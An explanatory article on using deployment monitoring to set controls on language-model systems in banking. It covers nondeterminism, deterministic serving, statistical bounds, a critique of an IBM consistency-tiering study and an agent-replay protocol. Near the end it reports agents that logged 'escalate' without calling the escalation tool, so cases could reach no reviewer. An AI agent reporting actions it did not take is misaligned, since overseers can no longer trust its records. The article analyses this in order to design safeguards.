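# Using deployment monitoring data to configure controls on language model systems

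## What monitoring records and which decisions it can change

Deployment monitoring means collecting evidence about how a system behaves once people depend on it. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The evidence about it is mainly the inputs it received, the outputs it returned and the scores that people or other programs gave those outputs. Banks, software firms and public agencies usually build a system around the model, with written instructions, a search step that fetches documents and code that acts on the answer. They also set controls, which are settings or rules that limit the model's use.

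Conventional software needs less monitoring of this sort. A payroll program that computes a salary correctly today will compute it the same way tomorrow, so its test results remain valid. A language model's test results can stop being valid in several ways, which call for different responses.

### Inconsistency, drift and broken invariants

An analyst at a bank might ask an assistant for the main risks in a company filing, repeat the request unchanged a minute later, and get a summary in different words. This is inconsistency, meaning different outputs for the same input under the same stated configuration. The word "stated" is needed because the bank can hold fixed only what it can see, such as the model's name, the settings and the documents, while conditions on the provider's servers vary where it can't see them.

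Reviewers at the bank also check a sample of summaries each month. Suppose they find mistakes in 2% of the sample in January and February, and in 6% in March. A change over time in a system's outputs or error rates is called drift. The reviewers can't tell the cause from these figures alone. The provider may have changed the model, the analysts may have started asking harder questions, or the filings may have been longer in March.

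An invariant is a condition that every acceptable output must meet, such as valid JSON (a structured format that programs can read), a required citation, or a total that matches the ledger. One output is enough to prove that an invariant was broken, as when a summary reaches a bank's client without the disclaimer that the bank's rules require. Inconsistency takes two runs to observe, and drift takes two periods with enough cases in each to rule out chance.

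Any of these can occur without the others. Differently worded summaries may all be accurate, and an assistant may omit the disclaimer every time. Published terms don't reliably indicate which problem is meant. For example, *LLM Output Drift*, an IBM study (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025), uses "output drift" for inconsistency, meaning disagreement between identical runs.

### Four decisions

The bank's bluntest response is to use a different model or keep the present one for only some tasks. A replacement should first pass an acceptance gate, a test with a stated threshold that a model or change must meet before release. The threshold might be "no missing disclaimer in 300 test summaries". The bank can run the gate as an offline eval, a scored test set whose outputs no user sees. It can also add a canary release, in which a small share of traffic gets the change first while staff watch the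 results.

An audit requirement is a duty to keep certain records, or to examine a system at set times or after specified events. The bank might have to store every prompt and summary for seven years, or re-examine the assistant whenever its provider announces a new version. An escalation trigger is a measured condition that sends a case to a person, stops the system, or rolls it back.

Different kinds of evidence suit different decisions. Code can check each summary for the disclaimer before anyone reads it, so a broken invariant is a good trigger for escalating individual cases. Drift appears only in totals, so it can justify a rollback or a fresh audit but can't show which summary is wrong. Inconsistency can't be seen in a single output and is mostly relevant to model choice and acceptance gates. It also affects record-keeping, because if a second run may not reproduce a summary, the stored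 copy is the bank's only proof of what it told the client.

### Live traffic, replay and controlled tests

Live traffic consists of real requests and the system's answers to them. It includes questions that no test designer thought of, and it is the only direct evidence of what users received. But it comes without correct answers, so it has to be scored by a person working through a sample or by an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs. The judge's mistakes then affect the measured error rate, and a change of judge can look like drift in the system. Live traffic is also poor evidence of inconsistency, since users seldom send the same request twice under the same conditions.

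Replay means running a recorded input again under a stated configuration and comparing the result with the record. For example, a bank can run January's questions through a model released in March to separate changes in the model from changes in the questions. This requires a log of everything the model received, including the fetched passages and the settings. Replay is more limited for conversations, because the user's second message was a reply to the old model's answer and may not make sense after the new model's answer.

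In a repeated controlled test, the operator writes or selects a fixed set of inputs and runs each one many times. This measures inconsistency directly, and the operator usually knows the right answers, but must judge how well the inputs resemble real use. Several frameworks that their makers present as monitoring, including the IBM study, rely on tests of this kind, so their figures describe only test conditions until someone checks them against real traffic.

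### Why identical requests get different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software draws one. The temperature setting controls how likely the software is to draw a token other than the most likely one. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference gives a range of 0 to 2, with a default of 1. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token. Above 0, the draw depends on pseudo-random numbers, and reusing the same seed, the number that starts their sequence, should reproduce the same draws.

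The search step can also make answers to the same question vary. If the bank's index has gained a filing since the last run, or two equally relevant passages come back in a different order, the model receives a different prompt even though the analyst typed the same question. Khatchadourian and Franco therefore sort the fetched passages by fixed tie-breaking rules. Whether such a case counts as inconsistency depends on whether the operator defines the input as the analyst's question or as the full prompt the model receives.

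Even with temperature at 0 and the prompt held constant, a model's output can still vary because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer may evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A language model adds up long rows of numbers for every token, and on a graphics processor (GPU) the order of those additions depends on the size of the batch, which is the set of requests the server is handling together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. When the row is alone in the batch, the GPU splits the work and computes (a+b)+(c+d), but when three other rows join it, the GPU keeps each row in one piece and adds a, b, c and d in sequence.

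A user who sends the same request to a language model server twice can get different results, because the results vary with the server's load, which depends on what other users send. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, rejected the explanation many engineers had given, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. A GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication on the same data returns identical bits every time, and so does the whole server when it receives exactly the same set of requests.

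The company then sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download). It got 80 distinct completions of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 wrote "New York City", both of which are correct. After the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, GPU routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions matched. This shows that changes in the order of addition had caused the variation. The figure of 80 comes from one prompt and one model, so it doesn't indicate how often models vary in general.

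A single changed token can alter the rest of an output because the model builds each later token on the earlier ones. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again at six requests per second, generating 512 tokens for each. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most pairs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions. A long summary therefore has more chances to diverge than a one-word classification.

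A model's text can change between runs without changing its final answer. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, always taking the most likely token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed for 790 problems (60%) and the final answer for 33 (2.5%). On Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed for 484 problems and the answer for 16. An operator who compares full text would therefore report a much higher rate of change than one who compares final answers. Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% across the three loads, so average accuracy did not show that answers to individual problems had changed. In a deterministic mode, Qwen produced identical text at every load but still got the same 84 problems wrong each time, for a score of 93.6%.

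### Deterministic serving in 2026

Organisations that run open-weight models themselves can now remove this variation. Most use a serving engine, the software that batches requests and runs the model, and two popular engines have a deterministic mode. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the mode LMSYS added to the SGLang engine, which also works at temperatures above 0 because each request's random draws are tied to its own seed. In tests of 50 trials each, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs, while the deterministic mode produced one. The deterministic mode was 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The other engine, vLLM, has a mode that an operator switches on with one environment variable. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page, in a copy from November 2026, still labels the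 mode beta and lists the models on which developers have verified it.

The slowdown depends heavily on the workload. LMSYS measured its 34% figure on an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Xin and colleagues tested larger models on four GPUs and found that SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per token as the ordinary mode. The worst result came from an overloaded server whose queue kept growing. Gond and colleagues found that one deterministic request among eleven forced the whole batch onto the slower routines and cut throughput by 56%.

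Research systems have since reduced the overhead of deterministic generation. LLM-42 generates text at full speed, then rechecks it in fixed-size blocks and redoes whatever fails to match, but only for requests that need determinism. A bank could ask for repeatable credit assessments without having its marketing drafts rechecked. CoRun pads every batch to the same size during generation so that the order of addition stays constant, and its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant kernels. Detent fixes the few values through which the batch affects which routine is chosen. It ran at 1.04 to 1.17 times ordinary latency, so the added latency is a weak objection to determinism for anyone able to install it.

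However, Zhao and colleagues limit the guarantee to the same hardware, GPU routine versions, number format and way of dividing the model among processors. An examiner who replays a 2026 decision on the bank's 2029 machines may therefore get different text even if the model is unaltered. Deterministic serving is useful for tests and for replay within one installation, but it is a poor substitute for storing the original output.

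Customers of hosted models have fewer ways to make replies repeatable. OpenAI has marked its seed parameter as deprecated and promises only a "best effort" at repeatability. Its *Advanced usage* guide describes a system fingerprint, a code in each reply that changes when the company changes its configuration. Microsoft warns that replies can vary even when seed and fingerprint both match, and Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* page doesn't guarantee identical replies for a fixed seed either. Some models no longer support the temperature setting. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it, so a bank using that model under a written procedure that requires "temperature 0" would have a control with no effect. For such models, the practical course is to measure how much replies vary and set controls based on the result.

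### What a clean test can establish

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero, but it does put an upper bound on it. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. At any higher rate, fewer than one test in twenty would end without a failure. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n.

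| Runs without failure | 3/n | Exact bound | Failures still plausible per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18.8% | 17.1% | about 1,700 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 99 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.003% | 0.3 |

Sixteen clean runs, a common size for a repeat test, are thus compatible with a failure rate of one in six. In the Feynman experiment, the "New York City" branch appeared in 0.8% of runs. At that rate, a test of 16 runs would miss it 88% of the time, and a test of 300 runs would miss it 9% of the time. By the same formula, an operator needs about 3,000 clean runs to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000. Human reviewers will seldom check 100,000 outputs, but a program that looks for a disclaimer in live traffic can. Operators can therefore set much stricter thresholds for invariants that code can check than for qualities that a person must judge.

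A bound on the failure rate depends on whether the runs were independent and where the inputs came from. Sixteen requests sent together at a quiet hour are processed in similar batches and may agree for that reason alone, so an operator should spread them over different days and loads. Three hundred runs of one question bound the failure rate for that question only. To bound the rate across the traffic, the operator can run three hundred questions drawn at random from it, but the result applies to the traffic as it was when they were drawn. The count has to start again with each new model version, and if a provider changes its model without notice, the operator will be citing a bound that no longer applies.

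## Choosing a model by repeat consistency in an IBM finance study

A bank that can't get identical output from its models every time can still measure how often each one repeats itself exactly, and favor the more consistent ones. In November 2025, Khatchadourian and Franco, of IBM's financial services business, proposed a rule for choosing models on this basis. They compared the text of repeated runs from five models, sorted the models into three tiers, and recommended the two smallest for all regulated work. The differences they measured are large, but 16 runs are too few to provide the certainty the rule requires, and a difference they attribute to model size may come from the servers.

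### Five models and three tasks

The researchers chose three tasks that resemble office work at a bank. In the first, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetched passages from the 2024 annual filings of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. The model used them to answer, with a citation, a question such as what JPMorgan's net credit losses were in 2023. In the second, the model wrote a short client message in JSON with three required fields: the client's name, a summary and a compliance disclaimer. In the third, the model turned a plain-English request into a query in SQL, the standard database language, which the test software ran on an invented database of about 1,000 entries.

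Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), ran on a local machine using the program Ollama. The other four models ran on IBM's cloud service, watsonx.ai. They were IBM's Granite-3-8B, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Medium-2505 from the French company Mistral, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Each model performed each of the three tasks 16 times at temperature 0 and 16 times at temperature 0.2, for a total of 480 runs. The researchers also sent one, four or sixteen requests at a time to see whether load changed the answers.

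### Comparing two outputs

The study's main measure is edit distance, the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Khatchadourian and Franco divide it by the length of the longer text, so the result ranges from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with nothing in common. They count two outputs as the same only if the distance is 0. The headline percentages are therefore exact-match rates, so a moved comma lowers a model's percentage as much as a wrong loss figure does.

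Relaxing the threshold wouldn't help much, because edit distance is a poor guide to importance. In a 500-character answer, changing "$1.00M" to "$9.00M" gives a distance of 0.002, while a harmless rewording might give 0.5. The researchers therefore added a second measure, "factual drift", which ignores wording and looks at citations and figures:

FD(O₁, O₂) = 1[citations(O₁) ≠ citations(O₂)] + 1[|num(O₁) − num(O₂)| > 0.05]

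Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if it is false, and the researchers report the share of runs with any mismatch. They describe the 0.05 as a 5% tolerance based on materiality, the accounting term for an error large enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts. As an example, they count a model that reports $1.05M instead of $1.00M as a failure, though whether it fails depends on how one reads the rule.

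| Reading of the rule | Does $1.05M fail against $1.00M? | What else follows |
|---|---|---|
| Any changed figure counts, as in the accompanying prose | Yes | The 5% tolerance has no role |
| The change must exceed 5% | No, it is exactly 5% | $1.04M would pass as well |
| The change must exceed 0.05, in dollars | Yes | A ten-cent change in a million dollars also fails |
| The change must exceed 0.05, in millions | No | $100.06M fails against $100.00M |

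Under the last reading, a typical program would flag the example because of a rounding error, since 1.05 − 1.00 comes out very slightly above 0.05 in standard double-precision arithmetic. The printed formula is also risky for ratios because it subtracts one figure from the other without dividing. If the software converts percentages to fractions, a loan-loss rate that doubles from 3% to 6% changes by only 0.03 and passes.

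A bank that adopts this measure should state the unit, the base of the percentage, and how it treats a difference exactly at the limit. It would do better to drop the tolerance for figures copied from a filing, such as JPMorgan's reported losses, because each is a single published number and an answer that is 4% off is wrong. SEC-QA, a benchmark of financial questions that Khatchadourian and Franco discuss, allows a margin of only 1%.

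The study's invariants require answers about filings to keep exactly the same citation tags, the disclaimer to match its template word for word, and the total that an SQL query returns to fall within 5% of a known total. The 5% tolerance is too loose, because the sum has one correct value. A query that dropped 40 of 1,000 equal transactions would pass. A reviewer learns little from the citation check, since one tag covers an entire filing of 1.4 to 1.7 million characters. The disclaimer check is sound, although a bank would not need it if ordinary code inserted the text.

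### Results and the three tiers

At temperature 0, the two small models gave identical text in every run. GPT-OSS-120B's output matched in 2 of 16 runs on each task. The bracketed ranges are the study's 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Questions on filings | JSON summaries | SQL queries | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% (80.6–100) | 100% (80.6–100) | 100% (80.6–100) | 1 |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% (80.6–100) | 100% (80.6–100) | 100% (80.6–100) | 1 |
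| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% (50.9–91.3) | 100% (80.6–100) | 100% (80.6–100) | 2 |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56.3% (35.3–76.9) | 87.5% (64.0–97.8) | 100% (80.6–100) | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% (3.5–36) | 12.5% (3.5–36) | 12.5% (3.5–36) | 3 |

Raising the temperature to 0.2 mainly affected the questions on filings, where Qwen fell to 56.3%, Granite to 87.5%, Llama to 56.3% and Mistral to 25%. These four models kept their scores on the other two tasks. GPT-OSS-120B stayed at 12.5% on filings and summaries and rose to 31.3% on SQL. More randomness should not make a model steadier, so the rise from 2 matching runs to 5 is probably chance.

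Consistency differed between tasks because some allow more varied answers than others. A list of Citigroup's main risk factors is long and can take many forms, while the sample prompt "Compute total amount across all transactions" has one obvious query of a few words. Perfect scores on such prompts don't show that a model would write the same query each time if the query had to join five tables.

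Some of the variation affected facts as well as wording. For Qwen at temperature 0.2, factual drift on the filings ranged from 0 to 37.5%, so in the worst condition about six runs in 16 changed a citation or a figure. The published tables give factual drift only for Qwen. A bank considering Llama therefore can't tell from them whether Llama's four deviating answers at temperature 0 changed a number or only the wording, which would matter more to the bank than the 75% consistency rate.

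The tier rule uses only C(M, 0), the consistency rate of model M at temperature 0. A model is in Tier 1 if the rate is exactly 100%, Tier 2 if it is above 50% but below 100%, and Tier 3 if it is 50% or lower. Khatchadourian and Franco approved Tier 1 for all regulated tasks and Tier 2 for SQL and other structured output. They labelled Tier 3 "non-compliant".

### A 100% threshold and 16 runs

The study's confidence interval for a perfect score starts at 80.6%, so a Tier 1 model might produce different text in almost one run in five. No number of runs can establish 100% consistency, but about 300 runs without any variation would bound the rate of variation below 1%.

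Under the rule, more thorough testing also makes a model more likely to be restricted. A model that gives its usual text 99% of the time has an 85% chance of producing no deviations in 16 runs (0.99¹⁶), but only a 5% chance in 300. A bank that ran the longer test would probably put it in Tier 2, while a bank that stopped at 16 would probably clear it for everything. A single run can change the tier. IBM's *Research Papers*, a summary page on the project's website, gives Qwen's rate on filings at temperature 0 as 93.75%, while the study gives 100%. The difference is one run in 16, and under the formula it would move Qwen to Tier 2.

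Sixteen runs are enough to detect the largest difference in consistency. Qwen as served on Ollama had 16 matches, while GPT-OSS-120B as served on watsonx.ai had 2 and was much less repeatable. Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if two models had the same match rate, gives p < 0.0001. The evidence for separating Tier 1 from Llama is weaker. The same test on 16 matches against Llama's 12 gives p = 0.10, which is not significant at the study's 0.05 threshold.

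The evidence for Qwen may be somewhat better than its interval suggests. Khatchadourian and Franco list its results separately for three load levels, with 16 runs per condition, and every condition at temperature 0 scored 100%. That would be 144 clean runs and a bound of about 2.1%. But Qwen would then account for 288 runs across both temperatures, which doesn't fit a total of 480 for five models.

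A bank can avoid the problem by setting its acceptance threshold on the upper confidence bound instead of the observed rate. If it requires 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs differ, a model can pass with no deviations in 300 runs, one in about 475, or two in about 630. A single deviation then leads to more testing instead of a new classification. Qwen averaged 2.8 seconds per filing question when requests came one at a time, so 300 runs would take about 14 minutes.

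### Size, architecture and serving software

Khatchadourian and Franco concluded that variation in very large models is "an emergent property of model architecture" and that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters are uniquely suited to regulated finance. Evidence on deterministic serving contradicts the first claim. Thinking Machines Lab removed the effect of batching from a 235-billion-parameter model, and Xin and colleagues did the same for Llama-3.1-70B. A large model can give identical output for the same input if the server computes in the same order each time.

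Small models can also be inconsistent. *Output Drift in Financial LLMs Workshop*, IBM's training material for the project, includes results from Paul Merrison of FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance. Merrison found that Gemma2-9B was fully consistent, while Mistral-7B was 100% consistent on SQL but only 33% consistent on filing questions. The tier formula would put Mistral-7B in Tier 3 on filings, below Llama, which has ten times as many parameters. Merrison concluded that consistency depends on the model, not its size.

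The study's design can't separate these causes, because several things changed along with size. Qwen ran on Ollama, while the other four models ran on watsonx.ai. Even the study's "cross-provider validation" compares Qwen on Ollama with Granite on watsonx.ai, so no model was tested on both. Khatchadourian (2026) partly fills this gap in *Replayable Financial Agents*, which put Granite-3-8B in Tier 1 on a local machine and Tier 2 on watsonx.ai. The model had the same name and size in both places, and the paper attributes the difference to variation added by the cloud service. The Tier 2 result conflicts with Granite's 100% score on watsonx.ai in the original study, so either the service had changed or the original 16 runs missed the variation.

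GPT-OSS-120B also differs from the small models in that it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a study of how hardware and batch size alter outputs, found that such reasoning models were affected most, because a rounding difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows. In *LLM Output Drift in Financial Workflows*, on the forum Hacker News, a reader suggested this explanation for the IBM result, and raffisk, writing as the study's author, agreed that variation in the reasoning was "likely a factor". The reader proposed switching the reasoning off, and raffisk replied that financial questions needed it for accuracy.

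Reasoning might also explain why GPT-OSS-120B scored 12.5% on all three tasks when every other model below 100% did better on simple queries than on filings. If the compared text included the reasoning, the study was measuring changes in that reasoning, and the SQL may have been the same each time. Comparing only the final queries would show whether it was, and would take little effort.

Model size may still affect consistency indirectly, because large models usually need several GPUs and the numerical study found that the number of GPUs could change a response. *Quantifying non‑deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that patterns of variation at temperature 0 differed by model size, as well as by deployment and prompting method. An earlier study cited in *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that changing only the software running the model moved benchmark scores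 by up to 16.6 points.

One such effect could make a model look more consistent in a repeat test than it is in live use. Many servers store the computation for the opening of a prompt and reuse it when the same opening arrives again, which changes how the server groups its calculations. Sixteen copies of one question sent within a minute would mostly reuse that computation, unlike an analyst's question that arrives once a month. A bank should therefore treat its result as applying to the whole setup it tested, including the server and its settings, and repeat the test when it moves the model.

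### One tier for three tasks

The formula doesn't account for the task, so Llama's 75% on filings determines its tier even though its output never varied on summaries or SQL. A bank that wanted a model to write client messages could reject Llama for a weakness on a task the bank didn't need it to do. Khatchadourian and Franco partly correct for this by allowing Tier 2 models to produce structured output. But that permission also covers Mistral's JSON summaries, and two of those 16 differed. By the study's standard of exact repetition, Llama should pass on summaries and Mistral should fail, yet both get the same tier and advice.

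Other evidence favours judging each task separately. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, ran three OpenAI models 50 times on five kinds of finance and accounting task, producing more than 3.4 million outputs. They found that consistency depended heavily on the task. According to Khatchadourian's summary of their results, the models were almost perfectly consistent when choosing between two labels and varied more on more complex tasks.

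People may also apply a tier to tasks nobody tested. Khatchadourian and Franco recommend Tier 1 models for credit decisions and present the credit case as something they had observed, but none of their three tasks involves a credit decision. To support that recommendation, a bank would have to give the model the same applicant's file many times and compare the decisions. The test would need to include some applicants close to the cut-off, where a small change is most likely to matter.

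### The proposed controls

Khatchadourian and Franco pair the tiers with a set of controls, beginning with fixed decoding. A bank would enforce temperature 0 centrally, so that no team could change it, and fix the seed. The seed has no effect at temperature 0, so their finding that five different seeds all gave perfect consistency is expected and adds no evidence about the servers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed can't remove differences in the servers' computation.

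Ordered retrieval sorts the fetched passages in a fixed order, first by relevance score, then by the priority of the section in the filing, and then by two identification numbers. It takes little effort and is worth having. How much it helps is unclear, since the researchers found that different retrieval orders didn't affect consistency at temperature 0. If each order stayed fixed while the model repeated its answer, the test couldn't have shown the benefit of a fixed order.

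In a dual-provider check, a bank would run its test set on two services before release and compare the results using the citation rule and the 5% tolerance. If both services run the same model, a difference points to how the model is served. Two different models will seldom produce the same wording, so it is more useful to compare their figures, citations and decisions. According to IBM's summary page, Qwen and GPT-4 agreed less than half the time.

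Multi-run consensus means asking the model the same question several times and proceeding only if the answers agree. How many questions go to a person instead depends on what the bank compares. If Llama gives its usual text on 75% of runs, the chance that three runs all give that text is 0.75³, or 42%. More than half of the filing questions would then go to a person, many perhaps only because one answer used a synonym. A bank that compared only the extracted loss figure would send fewer. Consensus also misses mistakes that the model repeats on every run, such as misreading the same line of a filing.

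The last resort is human fallback. Monitoring software would flag variation beyond a set limit and pass critical decisions to a reviewer. The researchers don't propose a limit, and choosing one is a separate problem. To measure this variation, the bank would also have to pay for a second run of at least a sample of live requests.

Record-keeping is the most useful part of the package, partly because it works even if the model never gives the same response twice. The test system stores each prompt and response with the time, settings and software versions. It also records the version of the document collection, the passages the model received, and a hash, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a character. If a filing is later amended, an examiner can still see what the model was given at the time.

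### Repetition, accuracy and the auditor

Khatchadourian and Franco state the main limit of their study: "we measure repeatability, not correctness." Their results don't show whether Qwen's 16 identical answers about JPMorgan's losses contained the right figure. A model that replied "not available" to every question would reach Tier 1. In *DFAH-Bench*, a later benchmark of agents that use software tools, Khatchadourian (2026) concluded that agreement alone cannot establish reliability.

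Khatchadourian argues that consistency should come first because a model whose answers vary may have a different accuracy in use than on a test sample. On this view, a bank can't validate such a model, and it makes sense to compare accuracy only among consistent models. This is mistaken for average accuracy. If a model is right 75% of the time, a random sample of 1,000 cases, each run once under normal conditions, will estimate that rate to within about 2.7 percentage points either way. The margin is the same whether the errors fall on the same cases every time or move around, because each sampled answer still has a 75% chance of being right.

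The argument is stronger for individual cases. If a customer complains about a refusal and the model approves the same application on a second run, the bank has trouble defending the first decision, even if the model performs well on average. Two applicants with identical files should also get the same result. These are reasons to want consistent decisions, but the wording of the explanations can still vary.

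A bank can more easily reproduce and fix mistakes that a model repeats, for instance by adding a rule for the type of filing it misreads. Mistakes that vary between runs are harder to trace, but a second run can expose them. Neither advantage makes up for a large gap in accuracy. If a consistent model is wrong in 10% of cases and a variable one in 4%, the consistent model produces 600 more wrong answers in every 10,000.

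An auditor does need exact repetition for some purposes. One is to confirm that a stored answer came from the model and settings in the log, since a matching rerun is strong evidence that nobody edited the record. Another is to isolate the effect of a change. If a bank changes its prompt and the old version already gave different text on every run, comparing single outputs can't show what the change did. Both purposes require deterministic serving, because a model that matched 16 times could still give different text on the next run.

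Most audit questions don't concern whether a model gives the same output twice. An auditor reads the stored message to learn what the bank told a client, compares it with the filing to learn whether it was right, and takes a sample to learn how often such messages are wrong. The conference organiser Informa Connect advises practitioners to document the range of outputs over many runs, with a decision rule for what is acceptable, instead of looking for one repeatable answer. In the phrases that Khatchadourian and Franco quote, financial authorities ask for traceable decisions, clear accountability and proper documentation, but not identical text. The US bank guidance on model risk that the study also cites has since been replaced.

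A bank choosing between Qwen and Llama for questions on filings could run a more useful test in an afternoon. It would take 300 real questions from its analysts' requests, run each one twice on the service it intends to use, and check every figure and citation against the filing. It would count wrong answers separately from answers that changed between runs. If Llama got clearly more figures right and its answers varied only in wording, the bank would have good reason to prefer Llama, the Tier 2 model.

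## Comparing repeated runs of financial agents

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a database lookup or a payment function. It calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, often several times before it answers. A bank might use one to review transaction alerts. Two runs on the same alert can both end in "investigate" even though only one checked the sanctions list. The IBM finance study compared only outputs, so its method would treat the two runs as identical.

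The Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH) is a protocol for running an agent repeatedly on the same case and comparing what it did each time. The operator fixes the conditions of the rerun, saves every attempt and inspects the cases where the records differ. Khatchadourian published the protocol in January 2026 and had revised it heavily by October. The results are modest and come from invented cases. The faults Khatchadourian found in the project's logs are more useful, because they show what a bank has to record before it can learn much from comparing runs.

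### Five levels of comparison

A replay has to state what it compares, since two runs can match at one level and differ at another.

| Level | Two runs match if they | A difference this level misses |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | end in the same label | One run skipped a check |
| Set of tools | called the same tools, in any order | One run applied a fix before validating it |
| Order of calls | called the same tools in the same order | One run looked up a different customer |
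| Arguments | also gave each tool the same inputs | The database returned different data |
| Results | also got the same values back | The model misread a value |

DFAH covers the first three levels. A companion study, DFAH-Bench, adds arguments and results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also counts variation in cost and notes that compliance audits are harder when the sequence of actions varies.

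The right level of comparison depends on the question. A customer who asks whether an identical application would get the same outcome is asking about the decision. If a bank's rules require a sanctions check before a payment, the set and order of tool calls matter more. In older records from eight models, Khatchadourian found 122 groups of runs in which the decision never changed but the sequence of tools did. Comparing only which tools the agent called would have caught 47 of these groups and missed the other 75. In 17 of the missed groups only the order changed, and in 58 the agent called the same tools a different number of times.

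### Case unanimity and the number of runs

DFAH's main score is case unanimity, the share of cases on which every run agreed. As with the IBM study's 100% threshold, more runs make a perfect score less likely, even if the agent stays the same. If an agent makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the probability that all runs agree is 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%, for three runs and 0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸, or 43%, for eight.

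This affects DFAH's data, because Khatchadourian ran local models eight times per case and hosted models three times to limit the cost. On one task, GPT-OSS-20B and Claude Sonnet 4 both had unanimous decisions in 84% of cases. If every case had the same split between two decisions, this would mean that GPT-OSS, with eight runs, made its usual decision about 98% of the time, and Sonnet, with three runs, about 94% of the time. An operator comparing two agents should therefore run both the same number of times per case, or draw random sets of three runs from the longer series.

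DFAH-Bench uses a different score, the share of runs that gave the most common decision. For the 90/10 agent, the expected score is 91% with three runs and 90% with eight, so it is much less sensitive to the number of runs. Using only a few runs still inflates the score for unstable agents. An agent that splits evenly between two decisions would average 75% over three runs and 64% over eight.

### Results on two synthetic tasks

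The October text uses 2,957 executions in 569 groups, where a group is one model's runs on one case. In compliance triage, the agent reviews a transaction alert and dismisses, investigates or escalates it. It has tools for checking sanctions, customer profiles and risk scores. In data operations, the agent handles an error in a financial record, such as a negative price or a missing security identifier. It can fix the error, escalate it or quarantine the record. Each task has 50 cases. The table gives the percentage of unanimous cases.

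| Model | Runs per case | Triage: decision | Triage: sequence | Data operations: decision | Data operations: sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 94 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8 | 86 | 92 | 84 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68 | 66 | 94 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 68 | 41 | not run in full | not run in full |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82 | 44 | 84 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72 | 44 | 64 | 20 |

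A seventh model, Granite 3.3, called no tools in triage, so its empty sequences matched in every case. This perfect agreement does not show whether the agent can repeat its work.

Sonnet's results in data operations show the widest gap between consistency of decisions and consistency of tool sequences. It made the same decision in all three runs on 42 of 50 cases, but used the same sequence of tools on only 13. DFAH-Bench reports that an average of 67.3% of runs followed the most common sequence for their case. Together with the 13 cases where all three sequences matched, this average implies that two of the three matched in 25 cases and all three differed in the remaining 12.

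Conversely, in triage, GPT-OSS repeated its tool sequence on 46 cases but its decision on only 43, so on at least three alerts it called the same tools in the same order every time but changed its recorded decision. The arguments to those calls may have differed, or the model may have interpreted the same data differently.

Case DQ-001 shows why a stable label can be misleading. All three runs recorded the same decision, but they made different lookups, and only one called the tool that passes a case to a person. Khatchadourian describes a similar case, DQ-030, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash recorded "escalate" three times. The first run checked historical fixes and reference data, then called the escalation tool. The other two made the same lookups but stopped without calling the tool.

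Whether this causes harm depends on the software around the agent. If the bank's system opens a ticket whenever it reads the label "escalate", all three cases reach a reviewer. If the system relies on the agent to call the tool, two of the three reach nobody, although the log lists them as escalated. A bank can guard against this by enforcing an invariant that every case labelled "escalate" must carry a ticket number from the escalation tool. Code can check this on each live case without any replay.

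### Faults in the logs

Some of these comparisons are less certain than the percentages make them look. When the software that extracted decisions from the agents' replies couldn't find one, it used the last label on the task's list and didn't record the substitution. Khatchadourian can't determine how often this happened. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, 16 such substitutions in 300 runs could have been enough to erase the measured gap of 5 percentage points between agreement on decisions and agreement on sequences.

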